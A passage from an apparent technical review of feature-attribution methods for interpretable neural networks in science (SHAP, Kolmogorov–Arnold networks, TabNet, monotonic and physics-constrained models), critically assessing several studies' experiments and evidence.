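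For example, a block three cubes wide, three deep and two high has a wall area of 294 m² and a roof area of 110.25 m². Its surface area is 294 + 2 × 110.25 = 514.5 m², and its compactness is 0.98. Changing any one of these numbers would change at least one of the others.

The dataset contains only 12 shapes, each with a unique compactness and a unique surface area. Either input identifies the shape and therefore the other four shape inputs. One model could predict perfectly from compactness and the three orientation and glazing inputs, and another from surface area and the same three. Their SHAP rankings would differ, and neither would be physically wrong.

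In the thermodynamic reference, Wang and colleagues expect both compactness and surface area to dominate less influential inputs such as orientation, so a model that uses only one of the two gets a lower score. If a model used compactness, ignored surface area and ranked every other input in line with the reference's three levels, surface area would come last and the rank correlation would be 0.31, the same as CFNN-Hybrid's. There is no evidence that CFNN-Hybrid does this, but its low score is compatible with a sensible use of the data.

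SHAP's treatment of missing inputs adds to the problem. The researchers don't specify which version of SHAP or what background data they used. If they used interventional SHAP, it would have combined one building's compactness with another's surface area and run the model on shapes that cannot exist. Even for an accurate model, the credit SHAP gives each shape input would then depend partly on predictions for impossible buildings.

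### Conflicting importance rankings for the same buildings

Smith's *Project Overview*, a student project at the University of Dayton, shows how much the ranking of inputs depends on the method. It reports three measures of each input's importance for heating load: its rank correlation with the load, the size of its standardised coefficient in a linear regression, and its importance to a random forest.

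| Input | Rank by correlation | Rank in linear regression | Rank in random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative compactness | 3= | 3 | 2 |
| Surface area | 3= | 1 | 3 |
| Wall area | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Roof area | 2 | left out | 6 |
| Overall height | 1 | 2 | 8 |
| Orientation | 8 | left out | 7 |
| Glazing area | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Glazing distribution | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The rankings place height first, second or last. Smith concludes that the linear model greatly overvalued height, but another explanation, based on the geometry, is that the random forest could get the same information from the other shape inputs. An expert list could therefore agree with one of these rankings and disagree with another.

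The signs are no more reliable. In these data, heating load rises with compactness, with a rank correlation of 0.62, although a compact building might be expected to need less heating because it has less surface through which to lose heat. The taller, two-storey buildings tend to be more compact and have higher loads. Smith's linear regression gives compactness the opposite sign, so an increase in compactness lowers the predicted load.

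That coefficient describes a change in compactness with surface area held fixed, which cannot happen. If surface area rises from 600 to 650 m², compactness must fall from 0.841 to 0.777. The regression then adds 4.2 to the heating load for the lower compactness and subtracts 4.4 for the larger surface. These are two of its three most important inputs, and a ranking by effect size does not show that their effects almost cancel.

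These rankings can be scored in the same way if the low level of Wang and colleagues' reference contains orientation and glazing distribution, which have the weakest correlations with heating load. The ranking by correlation, which uses no model, scores about 0.62, the same as the MLP. The linear regression scores 0.74, higher than CFNN-Boost, and the random forest scores 0.54. The comparison is rough because these importance measures are not SHAP values. But the random forest predicts far better than the MLP and still scores lower, so agreement with this reference is a poor test of whether a model has learned how the buildings behave.

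### How well ordinary models fit the building data

The dataset is easy to predict. Smith's linear regression explains 92% of the variance in heating load. The project also repeats the error figures that Tsanas and Xifara reported for a random forest and for iteratively reweighted least squares (linear regression that gives less weight to outliers).

| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.03 |
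| CFNN-Hybrid | 7.13 |
| Linear regression | 8.66 |
| Reweighted linear regression | 9.87 |
| CFNN | 61.64 |
| CFNN-Boost | 64.01 |
| CFNN-MoE | 81.16 |
| MLP | 411.60 |

The linear models and the random forest trained on 90% of the buildings, compared with 65% for the networks. This difference is unlikely to explain errors seven times as large.

Only CFNN-Hybrid is about as accurate as linear regression, and its error is still about seven times the random forest's. CFNN-Boost has the best rank correlation but explains only 39% of the variance. Its attributions are SHAP values for a function that misses most of the pattern linear regression would find. Even if these attributions matched thermodynamics perfectly, a scientist would have little reason to prefer them to the coefficients of a better model.

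The MLP's failure is more extreme, and a constant offset in its predictions can't fully explain it. A network whose predictions were all too low by the same amount could still have correct attributions, because SHAP values measure departures from a model's average output. But the MLP's average offset can't exceed its mean absolute error of 16.56. Removing an offset that large would reduce the mean squared error only from 412 to 137, if both errors come from the same test buildings. The variance of the load is about 104, so the corrected predictions would still be less accurate than predicting the average load for every building. The MLP had therefore also learned the wrong variation between buildings. Unscaled inputs or too little training could have caused this, but the paper doesn't give enough detail to tell.

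### Other weak MLP baselines

The MLPs also do badly in the paper's classification tests. Their accuracy is 34% on the Waveform data, which have three classes, and 50% on credit card default, which has two, about the same as random guessing. A standard additive model reached 85% on Waveform.

These figures are identical to those that Puri and colleagues reported for their own MLP in the CoFrNet paper, as are the MLP's accuracies on the other four datasets. Wang and colleagues say they took the CoFrNet results from the original study, but they don't say this about the MLP results, and they describe training every model, including the MLPs, on identical inputs. They probably copied the MLP figures too, because six newly trained networks would be very unlikely to reproduce earlier accuracies to two decimal places.

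The classification tests contain no attribution scores, but they weaken the broader claim that continued-fraction networks outperform standard ones. The standard network in those tests had not learned the task, so the comparison provides little evidence of what standard networks can do. Both attribution experiments have the same weakness. The MLP learned too little from the noisy data and nothing useful from the building data, and its SHAP attributions reflect those failures.

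### What the experiments support

Wang and colleagues interpret the noise result as evidence that a network's rational structure suppresses misleading inputs and strengthens physically consistent signals. This is plausible. The target formula contains sines, cosines and a product rather than fractions, so they did not simply choose a function that matches their architecture. CFNN-Hybrid and the basic CFNN learned it with few parameters despite the nuisance inputs. Someone who trained small networks with similar settings could reasonably expect cleaner attributions from CFNN-Hybrid than from an MLP.

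The formula does suit the architecture in one respect. The product can be written as

x₃x₄ = ¼(x₃ + x₄)² − ¼(x₃ − x₄)²,

and CFNN-Hybrid can represent each square exactly with a single polynomial unit. An MLP has to approximate the product with many units. This kind of built-in assumption is useful if many physical laws contain products and ratios. But the benefit comes from the functions the network learns easily, not from its formula being readable.

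The building experiment offers much weaker support. CFNN-Boost leads on two scores (by one step in rank correlation), but it fits the data badly, and the reference ranks inputs that are geometrically related. Different rankings of the shape inputs can describe the same buildings equally well, so the experiment cannot establish the paper's claim that the MLP follows "spurious correlations".

### An experiment that would test the claim

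The building data could provide a much better reference. The 768 buildings are a complete grid of 12 shapes, 4 orientations and 16 glazing settings (three glazing areas with five distributions each, plus no glazing). If researchers treated shape, orientation and glazing as three inputs, the inputs would be independent across the grid, so interventional and conditional SHAP would agree.

The exact Shapley values of the simulator's output can then be calculated using only averages. The expected load for a known shape is the average over the 64 buildings with that shape. If the orientation is also known, it is the average over 16 buildings. The calculation uses no trained model or expert ranking, and the reference has a sign and a size for each building. It does not divide credit among the five shape inputs because the data give no basis for doing so.

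The noise experiment also has exact reference attributions. For the true formula, interventional SHAP gives sin(x₁) to x₁, cos(x₂) − 0.607 to x₂, and half of x₃x₄ to each of x₃ and x₄. Comparing these values with a model's attributions would test much more than whether the signals outrank the noise. The researchers could also report the redundant inputs separately from the random and deceptive ones.

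With these references, the experiment would have four steps:

1. Train each architecture at many sizes and for different lengths of time, with scaled inputs and the same tuning effort. Include a tuned MLP, Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, boosted trees and an explainable boosting machine.
2. Repeat the training over many seeds and splits of the data.
3. Calculate SHAP values for every model with the same background, evaluating every coalition of inputs. For the transparent models, also record the built-in attributions, converted to the same quantity as the reference.
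4. Plot each model's attribution error against its prediction error on held-out data.

The continued-fraction networks and the MLPs should be compared at the same prediction error. If their attribution errors are then equal, better fit explains the continued-fraction networks' better attributions. If the continued-fraction networks still have lower attribution errors, their architecture improves attributions beyond what better fit explains. Comparing the built-in and SHAP scores of the same model would show any benefit from reading the attributions directly.

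## Built-in scores of Kolmogorov–Arnold and attention networks

Wang and colleagues scored their continued-fraction networks with SHAP, so their tests don't show whether scores read from a network's own components are any better. Users of Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) read importance scores from the learned curves on the network's connections, and users of attention networks read them from the weights on the inputs. In both designs, later layers can amplify, reverse or cancel the effects that appear in the first layer.

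### Learned curves on the connections

An MLP multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up at each unit and passes the sum through a fixed function. A KAN puts a learned curve φ on each connection, and its units only add:

hⱼ = φⱼ₁(x₁) + φⱼ₂(x₂) + …

Each curve is usually a spline plus a fixed smooth function with an adjustable weight. A KAN with no hidden layer is an additive model, and its curves are shape functions. Hidden layers let the inputs interact, because later curves act on sums that combine several inputs.

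For example, a KAN with three hidden units can compute f = 2x₁ + x₁x₂ exactly:

h₁ = x₁ + x₂, h₂ = x₁ − x₂, h₃ = x₁

f = ¼h₁² − ¼h₂² + 2h₃.

A reader can plot every curve in this network, but the curves for x₂ are two straight lines, one rising into h₁ and one falling into h₂. Neither line shows that x₂ raises the output when x₁ is positive and lowers it when x₁ is negative. The reader has to work through the second layer to find that out.

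### Input importance from the spread of the curves

PyKAN, the original software for KANs, summarises the curves as one importance score per input. It measures each curve's spread, which is the standard deviation of the curve's output over a dataset, and works backwards from the prediction:

1. The output unit gets a score of 1.
2. Each connection into a unit gets the unit's score, multiplied by the spread of the connection's curve and divided by the spread of the unit's total.
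3. Each hidden unit or input gets the sum of the scores on its outgoing connections.

If x₁ and x₂ in the example take the values −1 and +1 with equal chance, the spread of the output is 2.24. The three curves leading into the output have spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 2, so the hidden units score 0.22, 0.22 and 0.89. Passing these scores back to the inputs gives x₁ a score of 1.21 and x₂ a score of 0.32, which is close to the 4 to 1 ratio of the average SHAP magnitudes for the same function.

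But the score depends on how the network computes its output. Suppose the network has two more hidden units, both equal to x₂, and the output adds one and subtracts the other. The two units cancel, so all predictions, gradients and SHAP values stay the same. Each unit still passes 0.45 back to x₂, which raises the score of x₂ from 0.32 to 1.21, equal to that of x₁. KAN training usually includes penalties that shrink unneeded curves, which makes perfect cancellation unlikely. Partial cancellation is harder to rule out, and nobody can detect it from the scores alone.

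### Scores that change with the data range

A curve's size and spread also depend on the data that reach it. For example, the curve h² varies far more between −1 and 1 than between −0.1 and 0.1. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Shift-Invariant Attribute Scoring for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks via Shapley Value*. They focused on the hidden units of a KAN, which users score to decide which ones to remove. By default, a unit stays only if its largest incoming curve and its largest outgoing curve both exceed a threshold in average size. PyKAN calculates these sizes from the data it processed last, so running an unchanged network on new data changes the scores.

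Their alternative, ShapKAN, scores each hidden unit by its Shapley value. They trained KANs with five hidden units on four known functions, with inputs from −1 to 1, and scored the units on the whole range and on each half. The table shows scores averaged over 50 runs for two of the functions, x₁x₂ and the rapidly oscillating exp(J₀(20x₁) + x₂²), where J₀ is a Bessel function.

| Function and hidden unit | Method | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0 | 0 to 1 |
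|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating, fifth unit | Default | 13% | 27% | 32% |
| Oscillating, fifth unit | ShapKAN | 29% | 32% | 31% |
| Oscillating, second unit | Default | 29% | 57% | 47% |
| Oscillating, second unit | ShapKAN | 7% | 14% | 2% |
| Product, first unit | Default | 19% | 56% | 48% |
| Product, first unit | ShapKAN | 27% | 21% | 23% |
| Product, second unit | Default | 45% | 28% | 34% |
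| Product, second unit | ShapKAN | 49% | 55% | 55% |

Fan and colleagues use the fifth unit of the oscillating function to show how unstable the default scores are. The unit scores 13% on the whole range, and 27% and 32% on the two halves. Part of that instability comes from the scale, because the five default scores for this function add up to 100% on the whole range but to about 160% on each half. Dividing by these totals gives 13%, 17% and 20%. The product function is better evidence because its default ranking changes. The second unit ranks first on the whole range, but the first unit overtakes it on both halves. ShapKAN ranks the second unit first in all three cases.

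Removing units by ShapKAN score also produced slightly more accurate networks after retraining. The typical test error fell from 0.00055 to 0.00031 for the product and from 0.558 to 0.536 for the oscillating function. On the other two functions, it fell from 0.129 to 0.109 and from 0.619 to 0.612.

ShapKAN has a weakness of its own. It defines the value of a group of units as the network's average output when only those units are active. In the networks tested here, the output is a plain sum over the hidden units, so by this definition a unit's score is just the average of its outgoing curve. A unit that adds 1 to half the predictions and subtracts 1 from the rest would score zero. (The published code may calculate something slightly different, because Fan and colleagues report a sampling error that a plain sum would not have.)

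A score that changes with the data is not necessarily wrong, since global SHAP scores also depend on how much each input varies in the dataset.

ShapKAN also does not correct the importance of the inputs. Fan and colleagues deliberately leave out the input layer, where the method would amount to ordinary SHAP.

### Extracting a formula

A formula avoids many of these problems, because anyone can differentiate it or compare it term by term with a known law. The standard way to get one from a KAN has four steps:

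1. Train the network with penalties that favour few curves, and remove the weak connections.
2. Sample each remaining curve and fit it with every function g in a library, such as sine, exponential or square, in the form a·g(bx + c) + d.
3. Replace the curve with the function that fits best.
4. Combine the functions into one expression and retrain its constants.

If the true law is sin(x₁) + x₂², a well-trained KAN should have one curve that looks like a sine and another that looks like a parabola. But over a limited range, several functions can fit the same curve almost equally well, and small differences in training can change which one fits best.

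The choice of hidden units matters too. When Fan and colleagues scored the units for the product function on half the range, the default method kept the wrong ones and produced −0.01x₂ + 0.01eˣ¹ plus a constant. ShapKAN led to x₁x₂ plus a constant, which has the correct form. For tanh(5(x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ + x₃⁴ − 1)), ShapKAN led to

0.8 tanh(1.6x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 5x₃⁴ − 4) plus a constant.

This extracted formula has the right functions in the right places, unlike the default method's formula. But it gives x₃ about three times the weight of x₁, although the true law treats all three inputs identically. A physicist who read importance from the coefficients would wrongly rank some inputs above others. These results also come from only one network per function, because a person has to guide the extraction.

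Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, measured how much the outcome depends on the random seed and other training choices. They compared the standard method with their own, which takes the most important remaining connection, tries each of 25 candidate functions on it, retrains the whole network for 100 steps each time, and keeps the function with the lowest overall error.

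Both methods were tested on ten physics formulas from the Feynman lectures. The table gives the mean squared error on test data for four of the formulas, with the standard deviation over three seeds.

| Formula | Standard extraction | Extraction in context |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic energy in three dimensions | 1,310 ± 2,210 | 0.735 ± 0.394 |
| Friction force | 107 ± 143 | 0.072 ± 0.023 |
| Gravitational force | 0.140 ± 0.215 | 0.00029 ± 0.00015 |
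| Bohr magneton | 0.00072 ± 0.00012 | 0.00064 ± 0.00035 |

With only three seeds, a standard deviation well above the mean implies that one run did far worse than the others. If a scientist trained only one network for kinetic energy, the seed could therefore determine whether the resulting formula was usable. Problems also occurred with friction force, even though it is simply the product of two inputs.

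Sovrano and colleagues also varied the network's width, the strength of the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. Versions of the in-context method had the lowest median error on seven of the ten formulas. The error fell most for friction force, by 99.8%, from 9.49 to 0.0212. On the other three, the standard extraction did best, with curves built from Gaussian bumps instead of splines.

The in-context method uses much more computation, up to 2,500 training steps for each connection it converts, and the researchers did not give the methods equal computing budgets. They measured prediction error and left to future work the question of whether different runs produce the same formula. Two runs with equally low errors could still produce different physical laws.

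Accurate KANs can also learn curves that match no simple formula. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (Bagrow and Bongard, 2026) gives the example of a KAN with a multiplication unit that learned sin(x)/x. The network predicted accurately, but its curves were neither a sine nor a reciprocal. This is possible because multiplying one curve by any nonzero function and dividing the other by the same function leaves their product unchanged.

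Bagrow and Bongard define a network's symbolic fidelity as the share of its active curves that a short formula can fit. It was 0% for this network and 100% for their own version, which includes sines, reciprocals and other standard functions among the building blocks during training. They point out that even when symbolic fidelity is perfect, the formulas can combine into an unwieldy expression. A high score also does not show that the functions are the right ones. For example, the formula −0.01x₂ + 0.01eˣ¹ is wrong even though it consists entirely of simple functions.

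### A comparison with known gene networks

In *Kolmogorov-Arnold Network for Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture and the explainer separately and scored the results against a known answer. To find which genes activate or inhibit which others, they trained a KAN for each gene to predict that gene's activity from the activity of all the others, then calculated the KAN's gradient in every cell.

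The strength of a link between two genes is the share of cells in which the gradient for the input gene is at least one standard deviation above the average over all input genes. The link counts as activation if the gradient is positive in most cells and as inhibition if it is negative in most.

The reference is real, although the data are simulated. A simulator generated cells from six artificial networks and four networks taken from published biology, with 5 to 19 genes each. The researchers used ten datasets of 2,000 cells for every network. They then repeated the analysis with these changes:

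- **Architecture:** They replaced the KAN with three MLPs. One had the same layers, and the other two had a similar number of parameters, reached by adjusting the width or the depth. Nearly all the MLP results were slightly worse than the KAN's.
- **Explainer:** They kept the KAN but replaced its gradients with SHAP values from two standard algorithms. One of these, the deep explainer, did better than gradients on networks in which cells develop along separate branches, but significantly worse on the others.

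The first comparison supports a small advantage for the KAN itself. The second is harder to interpret because its scoring procedure suits gradients. In it, Tong and colleagues scored each method on whether it found the right type of link as well as the right genes. But the sign of a SHAP value does not show the direction of an effect, so a majority vote on the signs can give the wrong type of link even if every value is correct.

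Neither comparison tests the KAN's transparency. Gradients are just as easy to calculate for an MLP, and the KANs in this study have too many curves for anyone to read individually. With seven genes, each KAN has hidden layers of 13, 27 and 13 units, which makes 793 curves for every gene it predicts. The KAN's small advantage must come from learning a slightly better function.

On larger networks, an older method, GENIE3, did better. It trains a random forest for each gene and uses the forest's own importance scores. The table shows the chance that each method scored a true link above a false one, ignoring the type of link.

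| Method | 71 genes | 104 genes |
|---|---|---|
| GENIE3 | 77.5% | 73.5% |
| KAN gradients | 69.7% | 69.7% |

GENIE3's scores have no sign, so it cannot distinguish activation from inhibition. The KAN can. When the type of link also had to be correct, the KAN scored 63.8% and 62.6%, well above the other methods that predict signs.

On the branching networks, the model failed in a way that no explainer could fix. Tong and colleagues illustrate this with three genes. In half the cells y rises with x, in the other half y falls with x, and z is unrelated to both. Averaged over all cells, y does not depend on x, so a model trained to predict y learns to ignore x. When GENIE3 was given only the first group of cells, it assigned x 92% of the importance for predicting y. When it was given both groups, x got 48% and the irrelevant z got 52%. Even an attribution that described this model perfectly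 would miss the link from x to y.

### Land classification without a reference

*Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks for Spatially Independent Multispectral Land Classification* (Bauer, Härkönen and colleagues, 2026) compared PyKAN's importance scores with SHAP values for a random forest and an MLP. The models classified satellite pixels as farmland, urban, water, forest or bare ground. The researchers trained them on 2,400 points around Edmonton and also tested them on 600 points in Calgary. One set of models used five wavelength bands, and the other used one raw band and three standard indices calculated from the bands.

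| Inputs | City | Random forest | MLP | KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bands | Edmonton | 84.4% | 98.7% | 81.0% |
| Bands | Calgary | 97.3% | 94.7% | 97.3% |
| Indices | Edmonton | 88.5% | 78.8% | 94.6% |
| Indices | Calgary | 84.3% | 89.7% | 83.7% |

No model was consistently the most accurate. (The paper's discussion gives 94.6% in Edmonton for the KAN with band inputs, but that is the figure for the KAN with indices.) The KAN had five hidden units and 45 curves with indices as inputs, and ten hidden units and 100 curves with bands.

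Bauer and colleagues plot the three sets of importance scores side by side but have no reference ranking for judging which set is most physically consistent. The random forests relied most on Band 7, in the shortwave infrared. If a KAN ranks another band first, it may have learned something different from the forests, or the spread of its curves may measure something different from SHAP. Running SHAP on the KAN as well would distinguish between these explanations. A reference ranking would have to be chosen carefully, because the indices are calculated from overlapping bands and share much of their information.

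The researchers argue that the KAN is more transparent because its diagram shows how strongly each input feeds each hidden unit. This is true of the first layer, but a band's effect on the choice between urban and bare ground also depends on the second layer, whose inputs already combine several bands.

### TabNet's attention masks

Arık and Pfister (2021), in *TabNet*, introduced the best-known attention network for tabular data. TabNet makes each prediction in several steps, usually three to ten, and each step has its own mask of weights:

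1. A small layer scores every input, using the output of the previous step. It multiplies each score by a factor that shows how available the input still is.
2. A function called sparsemax turns the scores into a mask. The weights in a mask add up to 1, and many of them are exactly zero.
3. The network multiplies each input by its weight and passes the results through several nonlinear layers. Part of their output goes towards the prediction, and the rest goes to the next step.
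4. The network multiplies each input's availability by γ − M, where M is the input's weight in this mask. If γ is 1, an input with a weight of 1 cannot appear again. Larger values of γ allow more reuse.
5. After the last step, the network sums the positive parts of the steps' outputs, and a linear layer turns the sum into the prediction.

To get one importance score per input, Arık and Pfister average the masks. Each mask counts in proportion to η, the sum of the positive outputs of its step:

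importance of input j = Σ ηᵢMᵢⱼ / Σ ηᵢ.

"TabNet: Attentive Interpretable Tabular Learning" acknowledges that a mask weight would equal an input's importance only if the layers after it were linear. Even with linear layers, the two can differ. Suppose a mask gives two inputs, both equal to 1, weights of 0.5 each, and a linear layer then multiplies the first by 10 and the second by 0.1. The inputs contribute 5 and 0.05, although the mask shows them as equally important. The final layer can also cancel one step against another, which η, the weight each step gets when the masks are averaged, does not take into account. The average also leaves out any effect an input has on the prediction by changing a later mask.

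A mask is more reliable for showing what a step leaves out, because an input with a weight of zero cannot pass through that step directly. The early tests on artificial data relied on this property. In one dataset, the outcome depended only on inputs 3 to 6, and the masks were almost zero everywhere else. In another, input 11 determined whether the outcome depended on inputs 1 and 2 or on inputs 3 to 6. The masks highlighted input 11 and gave almost no weight to inputs outside the two groups. To get sharper masks, however, Arık and Pfister trained on 10 million samples instead of the 10,000 in their accuracy tests, and few scientific datasets are that large.

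TabNet was also trained to identify edible mushrooms, a task on which odour alone gives over 98.5% accuracy. TabNet gave odour 43% of the importance, while published scores from LIME, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, gave it less than 30%. The high accuracy from odour alone does not determine how much importance it should get, because other inputs carry some of the same information.

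On a dataset of personal incomes, Arık and Pfister found TabNet's ranking of feature importance consistent with established methods. Its rank correlation with the SHAP ranking they list is 0.64. Both rankings put age first, but marital status comes second under SHAP and ninth under TabNet. The data also include each person's relationship to their household, which largely reveals marital status, so the two methods may just split credit for the same information differently between these two features.

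Si, Cheng and colleagues (2024) later questioned, in *InterpreTabNet*, whether people can read TabNet's masks. They found that the masks often spread their weight over many inputs and overlap from step to step. They added a training term to make the masks differ more, and tuned it until each mask highlighted a few inputs strongly. Accuracy rose from 85.6% to 87.4% on the income data but fell from 99.9% to 96.6% on the mushroom data, below what odour alone can achieve. Their tuning criteria measure how easy the masks are to read, not how accurately they describe the model or the world.

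### Attention weights and SHAP on noisy data

In *A Neural Network Alternative to Tree-based Models*, Raieli, Jeanray and colleagues (2024) tested whether attention weights separate real signals from noise better than SHAP does. They used sTabNet, a network that applies attention weights to the inputs and then connects each hidden unit to only some of those inputs. They generated artificial data with 10 informative inputs, 90 noise inputs and six classes, and varied how hard the classes were to tell apart. Each dataset had 1,000 samples, and they repeated the training on 100 random splits.

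Researchers compared sTabNet's attention weights with XGBoost's own importance measure and with SHAP scores for XGBoost. As the classes became harder to separate, both XGBoost scores distinguished less between informative and noise inputs. The attention weights kept the two groups further apart. They also stayed more stable as the number of noise inputs grew.

Raieli and colleagues conclude that attention identifies the important inputs better than SHAP, though they recognise that the SHAP values reflect how well XGBoost predicts. XGBoost's accuracy fell more steeply than sTabNet's on the harder tasks and was close to chance near the hardest setting, so the result may show only that sTabNet learned the task better. XGBoost also ran with its default settings, which may not suit small datasets with 90 useless inputs.

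A further test removed inputs in order of attention weight and retrained sTabNet. Accuracy dropped sharply when the highest-ranked inputs were removed first. This confirms that attention found inputs that carry information about the classes, but not that the weights match each input's contribution to the trained network's predictions. Calculating SHAP values for sTabNet itself would test that and show whether attention separates signal from noise better than SHAP when both describe the same model.

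## Physical constraints, equations and evidence from the sciences

Transparency and consistency with physical law are separate properties. The linear model with weights (5, −2) is fully transparent, but one of its effects has the wrong sign. Conversely, climate scientists have built conservation laws into black-box networks. Many scientific studies of transparent models change both properties at once, so it is hard to tell which one improved the attributions.

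### Conservation laws in an opaque network

O'Loughlin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Moving beyond post hoc explainable artificial intelligence*, describe three neural networks that Beucler and colleagues trained to imitate convection in a climate model. The first had no physical constraints. The second was trained with a penalty for breaking conservation laws. The third had extra layers that force its outputs to conserve heat content, water and radiation.

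The unconstrained network was the most accurate in the climate it was trained on, but both constrained networks were more accurate in a climate 4 K warmer. The unconstrained network's score for violations of conservation laws (in W²/m⁴) was 458 in the original climate and about 300,000 in the warmer one. The score for the network with conservation layers was below 10⁻⁸ in both.

The conservation layers also constrain the network's attributions. Suppose two outputs, y₁ and y₂, must always add up to the input x₁. An input's Shapley value for y₁ + y₂ is the sum of its Shapley values for y₁ and y₂, so the interventional SHAP scores of x₁ for the two outputs must add up to x₁ minus its average. The two scores of any other input must add up to zero. This holds for both an MLP with such a layer and a transparent model. But the conservation law does not determine how much of x₁'s effect goes to each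 output, so the individual scores can still be wrong.

A penalty gives a weaker guarantee because it only discourages violations on the training data. The network may still violate the physical law on the unrealistic input combinations that interventional SHAP creates.

### A required direction of effect

Physicists often know that an output cannot fall as some input x₁ rises. A model that always satisfies this constraint is monotonic in x₁. In any such model, whatever its architecture, the interventional SHAP value of x₁ also never falls as x₁ rises, provided the other inputs stay fixed. This is because the SHAP value is an average of differences v(S ∪ {1}) − v(S). The second term does not depend on x₁, and the first is an average of outputs that never fall as x₁ rises.

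Polo-Molina, Alfaya and Portela (2025), in *MonoKAN*, build this constraint into a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN). They make each learned curve from cubic pieces that join at points called knots, and each piece depends only on the curve's height and slope at its two ends. To make the output rise with a chosen input, they impose these conditions:

1. The heights of the input's curves never fall from one knot to the next.
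2. The slopes at the knots are never negative.
3. The slopes are not too steep, because a steep curve could overshoot and dip between knots. If a piece has an average slope of d and end slopes of m₁ and m₂, then (m₁/d)² + (m₂/d)² must be at most 9.
4. The curves in later layers meet the same conditions, and no weight on them is negative.

During training, the algorithm repeatedly corrects any value that breaks a condition. The curves continue as straight lines beyond the outermost knots, so the guarantee holds for every input.

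These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, 2x₁ + x₁x₂ rises with x₁ whenever x₂ is above −2. The KAN described earlier computes this function exactly, but its second layer uses squares, which fall before they rise. MonoKAN's conditions would rule out that network, so the function would have to be represented another way.

Polo-Molina and colleagues tested the monotonicity constraint on a dataset of 488 job candidates. They trained four KANs to predict suitability from two psychometric test scores. Two KANs had no constraint, one had to be monotonic in the first score, and one had to be monotonic in both. All four were 85% accurate on test data. However, the unconstrained networks rated some candidates lower than others who had a lower score on one test and the same score on the other. The network constrained only in the first score still made such errors with the second,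 and the network constrained in both made none.

The researchers could see the faulty dips in the plots of the learned curves. Transparency made the error visible but did not prevent it, and neither did accuracy. The example is about fairness in hiring, though, and most of the paper's other datasets are also social or financial. The table compares MonoKAN with the best of the other monotonic networks on each dataset:

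| Data | Measure | MonoKAN | Best other network |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS reoffending | Accuracy | 69.0% | 68.8% |
| Blog comments | Root mean squared error | 0.1551 | 0.156 |
| Loan default | Accuracy | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| Car fuel economy | Mean squared error | 6.18 | 6.23 |
| Heart disease | Accuracy | 89% | 86% |

Most of the models compared with MonoKAN are MLPs that also guarantee monotonicity, so a network does not have to be transparent to be monotonic. MonoKAN's lead is small except on the heart disease dataset. Polo-Molina and colleagues compare only predictions and leave for future work whether the constraint makes SHAP or Integrated Gradients more stable.

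Requiring an effect to have a particular direction rules out wrong signs but does not limit the size of the effect. The requirement can also be meaningless if the inputs cannot vary separately. For instance, an engineer might require a building's heating load to fall as compactness rises. In the simulated building data, a model could meet this requirement without using compactness, by predicting the load from surface area.

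### A restricted formula language

A scientist can also restrict a model to formulas built from chosen variables and operations. Sepioło and Ligęza (2025) do this in *Symbolic vs Black-Box Explanations* using grammatical evolution, a search method that repeatedly varies and selects formulas allowed by a grammar. They compare the results with LIME and SHAP explanations of a random forest on two tasks.

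The first task is to determine whether a quadratic equation with coefficients a, b and c has two, one or no real solutions. The correct answer depends on the sign of the discriminant, d = b² − 4ac, so explanations can be checked against a known formula. Grammatical evolution found the discriminant and then a rule based on its sign, and classified every case correctly. The random forest misclassified 4–5% of cases near d = 0. When LIME and SHAP were used to explain the forest, LIME often gave the most importance to b and SHAP often gave it to c, and neither showed the formula.

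The set-up gave grammatical evolution a lot of help. Its first grammar contained a, b, c, the whole numbers from 1 to 4, and only the three operations used in the discriminant: subtraction, multiplication and powers. The data also included the value of d for each equation, which a second grammar used as a ready-made variable in the classification rule, while the forest had only a, b and c. A forest that also received d could have solved the task with a few splits, and SHAP would probably have given d nearly all the credit.

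The forest also predicted the number of solutions poorly, with a typical error of 0.59 on test data, compared with 0.23 on training data. LIME and SHAP may therefore have correctly described what the forest had learned, even though it had learned poorly.

Their disagreement is not clear evidence of error either, because the most influential coefficient changes from case to case. The slopes of d with respect to a, b and c are −4c, 2b and −4a. At (a, b, c) = (1, 6, 2), the slopes are −8, 12 and −4, so b matters most. At (3, 1, 1), they are −4, 2 and −12, so c matters most. A fair test would compare each explanation with the correct attribution for the same case. Sepioło and Ligęza instead rate the three methods as low, medium or high on qualities such as fidelity and stability, without measuring them.

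The second task uses the Iris dataset, which has four measurements of each of 150 flowers from three species. LIME and SHAP agreed better here, and both often highlighted petal size. Sepioło and Ligęza gave grammatical evolution extra hand-designed variables, such as petal length times petal width. A rule with two thresholds on this product was about 95% accurate, and rules based on the ratio of petal area to sepal area reached 96%.

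The rules are easy to check. For example, they leave a flower with a ratio of 0.21 unclassified, because the rule for one species stops at 0.20 and the next starts at 0.22. Such a gap would be harder to find in a random forest. But there is no known law for classifying irises, so the task cannot show that the rules are more correct than the SHAP scores.

The quadratic task shows that a symbolic search can recover an exact law if the grammar can express it and the data have no noise. A correct formula is then better than any list of importance scores. When scientists look for an unknown law in noisy measurements, the second condition fails and they cannot be sure of the first. If the grammar cannot express the law, the search will return a wrong formula.

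### Components that stand for physical quantities

Some designers give each part of a network a physical meaning. *A Gated Catchment Hydrology Model (GCHM) for Physically-Interpretable Rainfall-Evapotranspiration-Runoff Simulation* (2026) points out that adding physical information to a model does not necessarily make its internal structure interpretable. It favours using units that represent stores and flows of water, and learning the relationships between them from data.

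TetrisCNN applies a similar idea to phases of matter. Cybiński, Enouen and colleagues designed it for grids or chains of spins, each either +1 or −1 (*Speak so a physicist can understand you!*, 2024). Physicists distinguish the phases of such a system by an order parameter, such as the average spin, but they often have to guess which quantity to use.

Each of the network's parallel branches processes small groups of spins arranged in a particular shape, like a Tetris piece. The network averages each branch's output over the whole system and uses these averages to predict a physical setting, such as the strength of a magnetic field. A penalty, which is higher for more complicated shapes, switches off branches that add nothing useful. The phase transition is where the prediction changes fastest as the true setting varies.

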